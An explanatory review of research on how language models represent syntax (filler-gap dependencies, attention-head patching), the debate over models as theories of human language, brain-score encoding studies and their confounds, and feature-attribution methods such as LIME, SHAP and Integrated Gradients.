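Linguists have long held that sentences that look quite different can share a piece of grammar. In "I wonder what the lion ate", "what" comes at the start of its clause, but readers understand it as the object of "ate". They understand "the gazelle" the same way in "It was the gazelle that the lion ate". The displaced phrase is called the filler, the empty position after "ate" is the gap, and the link between them is a filler-gap dependency. The first sentence contains an embedded question and the second is a cleft, but many theories of syntax treat the link as the same in both.

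Researchers can test whether a language model treats different grammatical constructions alike by intervening on its hidden states, and several groups have done so. Drawing conclusions about human grammar from the results is harder, and a large published debate in 2026 was mostly about that inference.

### One direction for seven constructions

Boguraev and colleagues wrote templates for seven English constructions that contain a filler-gap dependency. Each template produces pairs of sentence openings that differ in one place, and this difference determines whether a gap follows the verb.

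| Construction | With a gap | Without a gap | Next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded question ("know") | I know who the man liked | I know that the man liked | . / him |
| Embedded question ("wonder") | I wonder who the man liked | I wonder if the man liked | . / him |
| Main-clause question | Who did the man like | Did the man like | ? / him |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked | The boy and the man liked | was / him |
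| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked | It was clear that the man liked | . / the boy |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked | That the man liked | was / it |
| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked | Actually, the man liked | . / the boy |

After "I know who the man liked", the sentence can end, because "who" is already the object of "liked". After "I know that the man liked", the sentence still needs an object. Researchers used DAS to find a direction in the hidden states of Pythia models that encodes this difference. They then applied directions learned from some constructions to a construction they had left out. If the model has a separate mechanism for clefts, a direction learned from questions should have little effect on them.

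A direction might transfer for uninteresting reasons, so the experiment had two controls. The first was subject–verb agreement, as in "The boy that the man liked" (is) and "The boys that the man liked" (are). The related words are about as far apart as in the other constructions, but the two versions differ only in number. The second contrasted verbs that need no object with verbs that do, as in "Last night some man ran" and "Yesterday that boy liked". The next token is again a full stop or "him", so a direction that just made full stops more likely would affect this control too.

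Directions learned from the other constructions changed the predictions for a held-out construction significantly more than those for either control, at every position tested in one-clause sentences. Models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters gave similar results.

The transfer depended partly on animacy, though. Half the templates had a person as the filler ("who", with "liked" and "him") and half had a thing ("what", with "built" and "it"). At the final verb, the researchers' regression implies an average shift in log-odds of about 11.2 when training and test sentences matched in animacy and 6.9 when they did not, although standard accounts of English give animacy no role in the structure of the dependency. Whether the training set had included the construction itself made no significant difference at that verb.

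Boguraev and colleagues compare this to the lexical boost in psycholinguistics, where people tend to reuse a sentence structure they have just encountered, and more so when the new sentence shares words with the old one. A simpler explanation is that changing the animacy also changes the verb and the pronoun, so the direction may partly encode an expectation of "him" rather than of objects in general.

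The researchers also looked at which constructions pass their mechanism on to others and which receive it. In a collection of 16,622 sentences from the web, relative clauses occurred 504 times and embedded questions 308 times, but pseudo-clefts and topicalizations only six times each. Rare constructions tended to receive more transfer, and frequent ones tended to pass on slightly more. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that a model gets enough examples of common constructions to build a solid mechanism for them, then reuses it for similar rare ones. The exceptions are topicalization, which is rare but receives little transfer, and relative clauses, which are the most frequent construction but pass little on. The researchers explain both exceptions as grammatically unlike the rest. That is reasonable, but with seven constructions and two exceptions, the frequency account is still closer to a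 hypothesis than a finding.

An extra clause weakened the transfer. On a fully modular view of syntax, the mechanism used in "I know who the man liked" should also work in "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". Directions learned from the short sentence worked on the first few words of the long one, where the model cannot yet tell the two apart. Their effect weakened at "said" and gradually recovered towards the final verb. The models seem to have learned something less general than the rule in a syntax textbook.

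### The heads that move the information

Different sets of attention heads could produce similar hidden states, and analyzing the hidden states alone would not distinguish them. Kumon and Yanaka therefore patched individual heads and feedforward networks, using the same seven constructions and a vocabulary of 4,275 words. In Pythia 1B, the same three heads stood out across the constructions, two in layer 7 and one in layer 9 (counting from zero). They appear to carry information about the filler to the verb, where later feedforward networks turn it into a prediction. A control task about capital cities gave a different pattern. Larger Pythia models and two Gemma 3 models also relied on a few heads shared across the constructions.

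The two studies complement each other. Kumon and Yanaka patched only between sentences of the same construction, so they showed that different constructions use the same heads, but not that those heads carry the same information in each one. Boguraev and colleagues moved information from one construction to another, but did not check which components had put it there.

Kumon and Yanaka also compared versions of the model from different points in its training. The effects of patching the hidden state were close to their final level after 4,000 of the 143,000 training steps for embedded questions, but were still below it after 10,000 steps for pseudo-clefts, which are much rarer. This gives the frequency account some independent support.

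The researchers also tested the three heads outside their own templates. They multiplied the heads' activations by factors between 0.8 and 1.5 and ran the model on BLiMP, a benchmark of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Amplifying the heads raised or preserved accuracy on the filler-gap categories, including sentences with a gap in subject position, which the templates had not covered. It also helped with subject–verb agreement when other nouns came between the subject and the verb. The heads may therefore track long-distance dependencies more generally, in which case "filler-gap heads" is too narrow a name. This is consistent with the agreement control in the earlier study, since one head can carry different information along different directions.

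Words like "any" and "ever" behaved differently. They need a suitable context. A sentence can start with "No student has liked any" but not with "The student has liked any". Questions, conditionals, superlatives and "only" also allow them. An early theory held that all these contexts share a logical property, which is that a statement about a class implies the same statement about its subclasses. For example, if no student ate fruit, then no student ate apples. Later theories distinguish several kinds of context, partly because questions don't fit the original definition. Kumon and Yanaka tested eight contexts and found that the important components, and the layers where they acted, varied between contexts. This seems to favour the later theories. But patching shows where information travels, not what it is, so the models could still represent a single logical property and compute it through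 different components.

The comparison also exposed a problem with DAS. When Kumon and Yanaka tested both methods on sentences with entirely new words and new templates, patching gave consistent results, but the directions learned with DAS failed to generalise. Even on familiar vocabulary, DAS underestimated the contribution of attention in the early and middle layers, although it agreed better with patching when applied to single heads. Boguraev and colleagues had not tested their directions on new vocabulary, apart from the switch in animacy, so their scores may overstate how abstract the directions are. However, patching, which involves no training, also provides evidence for their main finding of a shared mechanism.

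### Learning from a child's share of language

Pythia models learn from a web-scale corpus with far more language than any person ever encounters. In *Filling in the Mechanisms*, Desai and Nair (2026) ran a similar DAS experiment on a small model with the GPT-2 architecture. Its training set had about 100 million words, roughly what an English-speaking child has heard by age 12, and included speech to children, conversations and television subtitles. They compared questions such as "Who did the teacher like", which are common in speech to children, with topicalizations such as "The author, the teacher liked", which almost never occur there.

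The shift in log-odds was about 0.8 after one million words and about 3 after 10 million. By the end of the 100 million words, it had reached 10.6 for directions trained and tested on questions. Transfer between the constructions was weaker, at 7.8 from topicalization to questions and 6.2 from questions to topicalization. Desai and Nair had predicted that transfer from questions would be stronger, because questions are much more frequent. The difference disappeared when the model trained for longer.

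A child has heard ten million words by some point between the ages of two and five, but experiments suggest that infants have some sensitivity to these dependencies at around 18 months. Desai and Nair conclude that the model learns too slowly to be a good model of children, and that human learners need built-in biases specific to language. The first conclusion is fair, although it depends on their threshold for a strong effect, which comes from work on Pythia. The second goes beyond the data. The model is trained only on text, without speech or the sight of what people are talking about, and its slow learning does not show which of the things it lacks would speed it up.

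### The c-command thought experiment

Futrell and Mahowald (2025), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, use an imaginary result to work out what linguists could conclude from a model's internals. The result concerns c-command, a relation between positions in a sentence's tree. Roughly, a phrase c-commands its neighbour on the same branch and everything inside that neighbour. In "The boy's mother likes herself", "the boy's mother" c-commands "herself", but "the boy" does not because it sits inside the larger phrase. This is the usual explanation for why the sentence cannot end in "himself".

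Suppose that a researcher computes a representation for every pair of words and finds one neuron that is positive exactly when the first word c-commands the second. Futrell and Mahowald stress that no real result would be so clean. If it were, they would draw four conclusions:

- C-command is useful for processing English, since the model came to represent it without instruction.
- A system can learn it with relatively little built-in knowledge of language, which should lower confidence that people need such knowledge.
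- Researchers can use the same method to test rival theories about which relations matter.
- There is now a worked example of how a network of simple units, such as a brain, could encode an abstract relation of this kind.

The story doesn't provide enough evidence for the first conclusion. Even a perfect correlation between a neuron and c-command wouldn't show that the model uses the neuron, since the networks that Ravichander and colleagues probed retained information about verb tense even when it was useless for their task. A researcher would have to change the neuron's value and see whether the model began to accept "himself".

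If nobody finds a neuron that tracks c-command, there are at least three possible explanations. The method may have missed something the model does represent. The model may not need c-command even though people rely on it. Or neither people nor the model may need it, which would be a serious problem for the theory. The same uncertainty applies to the failure to find a shared mechanism for "any" and "ever".

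A positive result can support three claims that are easy to confuse. The easiest to establish is that a system can learn a structure from text, because one model that has learned it is enough. The filler-gap studies show this for English, at least for a dependency that is partly general. The second claim is that the structure is useful for prediction, which requires showing that the model predicts worse without it. Kumon and Yanaka's results on BLiMP come close, since accuracy mostly rose as they strengthened the heads, but the benchmark consists of specially constructed sentence pairs rather than ordinary text. The third claim, that people use the structure, doesn't follow from the other two and requires evidence from people.

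### Strings and hierarchical thought

Futrell and Mahowald argue that language models do not replace linguistic theory but can serve as "model systems" that suggest hypotheses about the brain and show how a network can learn linguistic structure. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published their article in its 2026 volume with 25 commentaries and a reply.

Bolhuis and colleagues consider language models useless for linguistics. In their view, the models analyse the probabilities of flattened strings of words, while the human mind generates hierarchical structures of thought that it may or may not express. They add that children build such structures with little or no relevant input, whereas models need enormous amounts.

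Futrell and Mahowald reply that learning from strings does not limit a system to representing strings, just as learning from sound does not limit a child to representing sounds. Probability and hierarchy are also compatible, since a probabilistic grammar can assign probabilities to trees. They describe an experiment in which Ahuja and colleagues (2025) trained models on English-like text where every verb was right next to its subject. The models preferred "The key to the cabinets is" to "The key to the cabinets are", although agreement with the nearest noun would have fitted the training text equally well.

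The reply is convincing on this point, and the filler-gap experiments strengthen it. The objection about data is harder to answer. Futrell and Mahowald accept that models need far more language than children do, but they see no evidence that built-in grammar is the main thing models lack. Models designed to process parse trees learn somewhat more efficiently than other models, but still far less efficiently than children. This weakens Desai and Nair's case for language-specific biases but does not refute it, because other such biases might work better.

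### Languages that no human speaks

Bowers and Mitchell start from Noam Chomsky's claim that people are born with a universal grammar that rules out certain languages, while language models learn possible and impossible languages equally easily. Kallini and colleagues (2024), including Futrell and Mahowald, tested the part about models by training GPT-2 on English and on distorted versions of it. Some versions scrambled the word order, and one placed an agreement marker exactly four tokens from the verb. The model learned real English fastest.

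Bowers and Mitchell object that the clearly harder versions were hard for trivial reasons. In one, the word order was random, so there was no order to learn. In another, each sentence length had its own fixed order, so the model had to learn what amounted to many languages at once. The model learned several other versions almost as easily as English, which Bowers and Mitchell think falsifies language models as models of human language learning.

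Futrell and Mahowald answer that every distorted version was harder to learn than English. They attribute this to the model's inductive biases, the preferences that lead a learner to choose one generalisation when several fit the data. For example, GPT-2 learns patterns among nearby words more easily, and human languages tend to place words that predict each other close together. They also doubt that people cannot learn impossible languages. In an experiment by Musso and colleagues (2003), German speakers learned an impossible variant of Italian about as accurately and as fast as real Italian. Bolhuis and colleagues cite the same experiment for the opposite view, because brain activity differed between the two languages.

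"Almost as easily" and "always harder" can describe the same learning curves, so the disagreement is largely about what the curves imply. A model that learns a counting rule nearly as readily as a real rule of English cannot explain why human languages lack such counting rules. It can still show that a learner without a universal grammar can acquire much of English, which is the claim Futrell and Mahowald's argument mainly depends on.

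### Evidence from one language

All three filler-gap studies used English. In another commentary, Ármannsson, Nowenstein and Sigurðsson report tests of 2024 language models on a pattern of gender agreement inside Icelandic noun phrases. Native speakers accepted 99% of the grammatical sentences and 0.3% of the ungrammatical ones. The best model reached 57% accuracy, and almost all the others scored below chance. Children seem to master the pattern after hearing at most 20 million words. The models had presumably seen far more, since the largest Icelandic corpus online has about 2.6 billion words. The researchers found no exceptions to the pattern in that corpus.

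Futrell and Mahowald agree that the field urgently needs work on more languages. But because children learn all languages on roughly the same timescale, they would find it extremely surprising if a general-purpose learner could master English but could not, even in principle, master other languages. This argument is plausible for learnability, and newer models may well handle the Icelandic sentences, but it gives less reason to expect the same mechanisms across languages. Kumon and Yanaka note that a different word order may require a different processing strategy, so the three attention heads they identified might have no counterpart in a model of another language. Boguraev and colleagues mention that even behavioural results are mixed for Norwegian, which has different constraints on filler-gap dependencies.

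### Marr's levels and the alien visitors

Resnik accepts language models as tools but not as models of the mind. He relies on the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of explanation. The computational level covers what problem a system solves and why, the algorithmic level the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level the physical parts that carry out those steps. For example, a clerk and a computer can solve the same problem, alphabetizing names, with different steps and very different physical parts.

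Resnik sees no real correspondence between a transformer and a brain at the level of implementation. At the computational level, he doubts that a single elegant principle can explain an ability that evolution put together piecemeal. The algorithmic level matters most for interpretability. Futrell and Mahowald had argued that a hard problem has few solutions, so two systems that master language will probably arrive at similar ones. Resnik counters that sharks and dolphins face similar problems in catching prey, yet sharks detect electric fields and dolphins use echoes. He also imagines two aliens who absorb nearly everything ever written and become superb conversationalists within a year, and he sees no reason to expect their minds to work like ours.

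Futrell and Mahowald reply that they would want to study the aliens immediately. They argue that a dolphin scientist who suddenly had sharks to examine would learn a lot about what catching prey requires. They also cite vision research in which networks trained to recognise objects developed stages that resemble those in the primate visual system. But they acknowledge that convergence may be possible in theory and still not happen.

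This is a good defence of studying language models, but it doesn't show that the findings apply to people. A dolphin researcher who found electric sensors in a shark would not conclude that dolphins have them. Finding similar attention heads in Pythia and Gemma is also weak evidence about people, because both models are transformers that learned to predict text.

The filler-gap results at least suggest experiments with people. If speakers share one mechanism between constructions in the way the models seem to, reading a question should make a following cleft easier to process, and the benefit should be larger when both fillers refer to people than when one refers to a person and the other to a thing. Desai and Nair cite studies in which adults behave similarly across several filler-gap constructions, but linguists predicted that long before anyone could examine a language model. Testing for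 the animacy effect would be more informative because the standard theories do not predict it.

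## Comparing language models with brain and reading data

An experiment like the one on animacy tests a single prediction, but researchers can also compare models with people more broadly. They record brain activity while people read or listen, then measure how well a model's hidden states predict it. The predictions are often better than chance, and some researchers have concluded that the brain, like a language model, processes language by predicting the next word. Others have traced much of the match to simpler causes, such as sentence length.

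### How an encoding model produces a brain score

The widely used Pereira2018 dataset comes from ten people who read short passages one sentence at a time in an fMRI scanner. The scanner measures blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity, in small cubes of tissue called voxels. The dataset has one number per voxel for each sentence.

To build an encoding model, researchers run a language model on the same passages and reduce its hidden states at one layer to a single vector h per sentence, for example by adding up the vectors of all the tokens. For each voxel, they then fit a linear regression that predicts the activity y:

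ŷ = w·h + b

In GPT2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, h has 1,600 numbers, but the two experiments in Pereira2018 have only 384 and 243 sentences. With so few sentences, an ordinary regression could fit pure noise, so most researchers use ridge regression, which penalises large weights. They then predict the activity for sentences they kept out of the fitting and compare the predictions with the measurements:

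brain score = corr(ŷ, y)

The final score is usually an average over voxels and participants. Some researchers divide it by a noise ceiling, an estimate of the best score possible given the noise in the recordings. The method also works for speech. *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain* (2023) fitted a regression of this kind for each of 304 people who had listened to stories.

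An encoding model is essentially a linear probe that predicts brain activity instead of labels. A researcher who probes for grammatical number knows what "plural" means, but nobody knows in advance what a voxel's activity represents. A high brain score therefore shows that the hidden states and the voxel share some information, but not what that information is.

### The claim that brains predict the next word

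In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues scored 43 models on Pereira2018 and two other datasets. GPT2-XL did best and reached the noise ceiling on one of the three, and models that were better at predicting the next word tended to have higher brain scores. The team took this as evidence that "predictive processing fundamentally shapes the language comprehension mechanisms in the human brain", as Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) recount in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*. Transformers with random weights also scored surprisingly well, so the team thought the architecture itself might make a model more brain-like.

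Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) reported in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* that activity recorded from electrodes on the brain reflects a prediction of the next word before the listener hears it. *Reassessing prediction in the brain* (2024) disputes this interpretation. Neighbouring words in a story are related, so activity left over from earlier words could produce the same pattern.

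Another problem is that GPT-2's last layers are the best at predicting the next word, but layers closer to the middle usually predict brain activity better. In *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, Antonello and Huth (2023) offer the alternative explanation that a model discovers generally useful features of language while learning to predict words, and that these features account for its fit to brain activity.

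### Sentence length, position and familiar words

Part of the 2021 result came from the team assigning sentences to the training and test sets at random, which often put sentences from the same passage in both. Brain recordings made close together in time resemble each other, partly for reasons unrelated to the text. Hadidi and colleagues built a baseline that contains no language. It gives sentences from the same passage similar vectors and sentences from different passages unrelated ones. With random splits, it roughly matched or outperformed GPT2-XL on all three datasets. When the researchers held out whole passages instead, the baseline necessarily scored zero, and GPT2-XL's score fell but stayed above it.

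In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) also held out whole passages, and asked why an untrained GPT2-XL can predict the brain activity in Pereira2018. Two simple features, the number of words in a sentence and the sentence's position in the passage, accounted for 98.4% of the variance that the untrained model explained in one experiment and 100% in the other. Adding the untrained model to a regression on these features did not significantly improve the predictions for any voxel.

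A random network can encode sentence length and sentence position by accident. Its first feedforward network gives every token's vector a positive average, so the sum over tokens grows with sentence length. Its position vectors are also random, but they are the same for every passage, so sentences at the same position in different passages get similar vectors.

The researchers then added further features to see how much of the trained model's score they could account for:

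| Features in the regression | Share of trained GPT2-XL's explained variance, experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| + one fixed vector per word | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| + word senses (a mouse as animal or device) | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| + sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

Unlike sentence length, word meaning is more than a nuisance variable. If a model and a brain both respond to which words a sentence contains, they share something real about language. But a fixed vector per word involves no prediction and almost no context, so overlap that these vectors can explain is poor evidence that the model and the brain share a computation. The last row is harder to interpret because the vectors for sentence structure came from a language model's own hidden states.

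These datasets are small, and Feghhi and colleagues note that context might matter more in datasets with many hours of recordings per person. Hadidi and colleagues found that models that use context predict the brain better than fixed word vectors on all three datasets. They also stress that many other studies avoid random splits and control for simple features.

### Stricter controls and three languages

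Researchers have also tested the match in other recordings. Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, required a model to beat both simple variables, such as word timing, and stricter controls. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) lists similar controls and the alternative explanation each one addresses. For example, random features with as many dimensions as the model's show how well a flexible regression can predict the recordings by itself. Shifting the model's features in time preserves their slow trends but breaks the features' link to particular words.

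In 196 of Jia's 414 comparisons, the model beat the simple variables, but none passed when the model also had to beat the best of the stricter controls. An artificial signal planted in the data did pass, so the procedure can produce a positive result. However, the model's raw score was above zero in only 35 of the 414 comparisons, so in most cases there was no match for the controls to explain. The result is therefore weak evidence about datasets where models do predict brain activity. Jia also limits the conclusion to the data analysed.

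Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, did find a match. They used recordings of 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. A multilingual BERT predicted activity in many of the same regions for all three languages. Three further results fit poorly with a shared computation:

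- Later layers did not correspond to later stages of processing in the brain. Most pairs of layers predicted most regions about equally well.
- FastText's fixed word vectors predicted activity at least as well as BERT did.
- BERT's ability to predict words improved towards its last layer, but its brain scores did not follow that pattern.

In 46 of 416 regions, BERT's last layer explained some activity that its input vectors could not, so context helped. It might have helped more if the researchers had given the model more than the current sentence, which averaged 15 words.

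The scanner also took only one image every two seconds, which is too slow to follow individual words. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) reports that the order of a model's layers tracks the time course of brain responses to a word, and that models with a closer match also predict brain responses better (a correlation of 0.54). But both measures rise with model size and context length, so the correlation doesn't show that one causes the other.

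### Models trained on proteins and code

Parra (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, tested models trained on protein sequences with the 243-sentence part of Pereira2018. These models had brain scores of 0.03 or less, compared with 0.23 for the weakest model trained on text. This gap would be unexpected if brain scores reflected only sentence length and position, but the comparison isn't demanding, because a protein model's vocabulary consists of amino acids and can barely represent English words. Removing position information from the text models also lowered their scores by up to 0.4, as expected if position accounts for part of the match.

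A follow-up in November is much better controlled. For Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, the comparison was between 25 small GPT-2 models with one shared vocabulary. Five learned from simple English stories and 20 from computer code in four forms, from Python to machine code. The average scores were:

| Dataset | Random weights | Code | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira2018 (243 sentences) | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.122 |
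| Tuckute2024 | 0.274 | 0.266 | 0.325 |
| Blank2014 | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.054 |
| Fedorenko2016 | 0.175 | 0.170 | 0.170 |

English training gave a significant advantage over code on the first two datasets and none on the others. So the match can depend on something a model learns from language, although on Pereira2018 a random network already gets about half of the English models' score. This seems to count against the claim about prediction, because all 25 models learned to predict the next token, yet doing so raised the code models' scores by almost nothing. Shuffling the words of the training stories did not detectably lower the score, so the English models' advantage probably didn't come mainly from learning word order.

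### A model trained to lose the match

Comparing separately trained models can't show whether the models rely on the information they share with the brain. Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, tried to remove that information. They gave BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B an output layer that learned to predict fMRI recordings of people reading stories, while training the rest of each model to make its hidden states less useful for that prediction. A second objective preserved each model's ability to predict words. Control models received the same training with the brain images in scrambled order.

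The researchers then used probes to test both groups for grammar, meaning and other linguistic properties on more than 200 datasets. The models that had lost their match with the brain recordings did worse overall. The difference was significant for BERT and Llama, but GPT-2's results narrowly missed significance on one set of recordings (p = 0.055) and were inconsistent on the other. In the reverse experiment, models trained to better predict brain activity outperformed the controls in every setting, but did not always outperform the original model.

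Merlin and Toneva conclude that the match with the brain is necessary for linguistic competence. A simpler explanation is that brain activity reflects which words people read, so removing whatever predicts it also removes information about words. The control training used scrambled images, which are unrelated to the text, so it had no such information to remove. A better control would remove something equally informative about the text that doesn't come from a brain, such as fixed word vectors. The benchmark also relies on probes, so it can't show what the models use.

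In the experiment, the altered models predicted brain activity much less well, but their ability to predict words was not significantly different from that of the controls. The result separates two abilities that the 2021 claim linked.

### Matching features to brain regions

SAEs can help identify what a model and a brain have in common. In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) replaced GPT2-XL's hidden states with SAE features in an encoding model of brain activity in eight people listening to stories. They had GPT-4 sort the features by type and checked a sample by hand. At one middle layer, features related to meaning scored 0.285 on their own, compared with 0.304 for all features together. Random features with the same total variance reached 0.213. Much of the score therefore doesn't depend on picking the right features.

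Their test of location is more informative. Before looking at the results, the researchers used earlier brain studies to predict which of five kinds of meaning would be linked to activity in which of five brain regions. For example, they expected features about places to predict activity in the angular gyrus, towards the back of the brain. They marked ten of the 25 possible pairs as likely. Seven pairs were significant, and six of those were among the ten. This is good evidence that the features capture distinctions in meaning that also matter in the brain, and sentence length could hardly produce the same pattern. The result doesn't show that the brain arrives at those distinctions by predicting words.

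In *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026) used SAE features to generate a new hypothesis that further brain experiments could test. They found a group of voxels, unexplained by previous analyses, that responded to sentences about people. In five of the eight participants, similar voxels lay mostly in an area associated with thinking about other people's minds, although the search for them had not used location.

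The same study separated the content of a sentence from how predictable its words are. In one frontal region, SAE features added no significant information beyond predictability, while regions in the temporal lobe responded more to content.

### Surprisal and reading times

The usual measure of predictability is surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it:

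surprisal(w) = −log₂ P(w | preceding words)

The less probable a word is, the higher its surprisal, which is 1 bit at a probability of 1/2 and 6 bits at 1/64. People tend to read high-surprisal words more slowly, and language models have made it possible to measure this effect in many languages. But surprisal doesn't explain all the variation in reading times. Guo and colleagues found that their meaning features improved predictions of reading times even after they had accounted for surprisal, word length and word frequency.

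In *Across the Levels of Analysis*, another commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article, Nair and Phillips (2026) argue that surprisal describes how difficult a word is without explaining what makes it difficult for people. In a language model, the effect of predictability comes entirely from probabilities, but in people it may have other causes. Psychologists also try to separate whether a word fits the context from whether it is merely associated with the words in it, while model probabilities mix the two. "Arrested" is closely associated with both "policeman" and "thief", but readers also have to work out who arrested whom. Nair and Phillips cite evidence that model probabilities don't fully capture how people respond when such roles are reversed, or how much readers slow down when a sentence turns out to have a different structure from the one they expected.

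Some researchers want psycholinguists to return to Marr's algorithmic level and describe the mental steps that make a word easy or hard to process. One candidate is a predictive coding model, in which each level of processing predicts the activity of the level below and passes on the errors. Such models already predict reading times about as well as language models of similar size, and their internal quantities correspond to proposed steps in human processing.

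## Feature attribution: scoring the words of the input

Surprisal shows how unlikely a word is under a language model, but not which earlier words made it unlikely. Feature attribution scores each part of the input, or feature, for its contribution to one output. Features are usually tokens, and users see the scores as highlights. If a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", "keys" should ideally be highlighted more strongly than "cabinet".

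The common methods define "contribution" differently, though, so they can give different scores for the same model and input without any of them being wrong.

### Removing words

The simplest method, leave-one-out, removes feature i and measures how far the output falls:

aᵢ = f(x) − f(x without i)

Here f(x) is a single number, such as the probability of "are". Deleting a word can leave an ungrammatical sentence, and part of the change may come from that. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, treat the token as unknown instead of deleting it:

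Aᵢ = log [ P(response | prompt) / P(response | prompt with token i unknown) ]

The lower probability is an average over every token that could fill the position, with more weight on tokens to which the model assigns a higher probability there. If "are" has a probability of 0.8 after "The keys to the cabinet" and 0.4 on average when the second word could be anything, "keys" scores log 2, or about 0.69.

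Both versions change one word at a time, which causes trouble when words are redundant. If a review calls a film "awful" and "dreadful", and either word is enough for a negative verdict, removing one changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives both words a score of zero.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, removes several words at once. It makes many copies of the text with random words missing, runs the model on each copy and fits a linear model to the outputs:

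g(z) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢ zᵢ

The variable zᵢ is 1 if the copy contains word i and 0 if it doesn't, and φᵢ is the word's score. The fit minimises

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

The weight π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original text, so the linear model has to match the real one only near this text. Ω(g) penalises complicated explanations. Some copies lack both "awful" and "dreadful", so both words can receive credit.

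Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, object that LIME's users choose π and Ω by rule of thumb. Their own method, SHAP, estimates Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide the proceeds of a joint project among its participants. Imagine starting with no features and adding them one by one. A feature's Shapley value is the change in output when it arrives, averaged over every possible order of arrival:

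φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

M is the number of features, the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. A 20-word text has more than a million subsets of words, so in practice SHAP uses a sample of them. Lundberg and Lee also proved that LIME's regression produces Shapley values with one choice of π and no penalty.

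Someone must still choose what replaces an absent word in the model's input. One option is to fill the gap from a fixed reference, regardless of the other words. Another is to fill it with words that are likely given the ones present. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that these options agree only if the features are independent, which words in a sentence are not. Suppose a model's output depends on "Francisco" but not on "San". The first option gives "San" no credit, while the second may give it about half, because "San" makes "Francisco" likely.

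### Following the gradient

For a linear model, a feature's contribution is its value times its coefficient. A neural network has no fixed coefficients, but it has gradients, which show how fast the output changes when a feature changes slightly. This suggests the score

aᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

Words are not numbers, so for text the method scores each number in a token's embedding and adds up the results.

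Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show how this can fail. Their example is a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, although without it the output would be 0. Their alternative, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input:

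IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5, so x scores 2 × 0.5 = 1. Software replaces the integral with a sum, usually over 20 to 300 points. For text, Sundararajan and his co-authors suggest a vector of zeros as the baseline for each embedding. The points between that vector and a real embedding don't correspond to any word, so some of the gradients are computed at inputs that no real text produces.

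### Four answers for one product

The differences are easy to see in the function f = x₁·x₂ with inputs x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, an output of 6, and a baseline of (0, 0).

| Method | Calculation for x₁ | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 2·3 − 0·3 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Gradient times input | 2 × 3, since the gradient equals x₂ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Shapley values | average of 0 (x₁ arrives first) and 6 (x₁ arrives second) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
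| Integrated Gradients | 2 × 1.5, the average of 3α along the line | 3 | 3 | 6 |

All four are correct, but they measure different things. The leave-one-out scores show that removing either input lowers the output by 6, because the product becomes zero. They aren't shares of the output, so they need not add up to 6. Gradient times input measures the effect of small proportional changes. For example, raising x₁ by 1%, from 2 to 2.02, raises the output by 1% of 6, or 0.06.

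Shapley values and Integrated Gradients divide the 6 between the inputs, giving x₁ a score of 3. Both satisfy completeness, meaning the scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. But adding x₁ to the baseline doesn't change the output, and removing it from the full input lowers the output by 6, so the score of 3 doesn't measure either effect.

The function 1.5x₁ + x₂ also gives 6 at this point, and all four methods give 3 to each input. Someone who sees only the Shapley values therefore can't tell whether the effect of one input depends on the other. This matters for text, where words like "not" change the effect of their neighbours. Sun describes highlights that score pairs of tokens instead. For example, when a model checks a claim about a person named Rodney against evidence, its answer may depend on the name occurring in both, which separate scores for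 the two occurrences can't show.

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients can also disagree with each other. Take the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two inputs, at the point (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁ because x₁ is the smaller input all along the line from the baseline (0, 0) to that point. Shapley values give each input 0.5. Sundararajan and his co-authors concede that preferring one result is "somewhat subjective".

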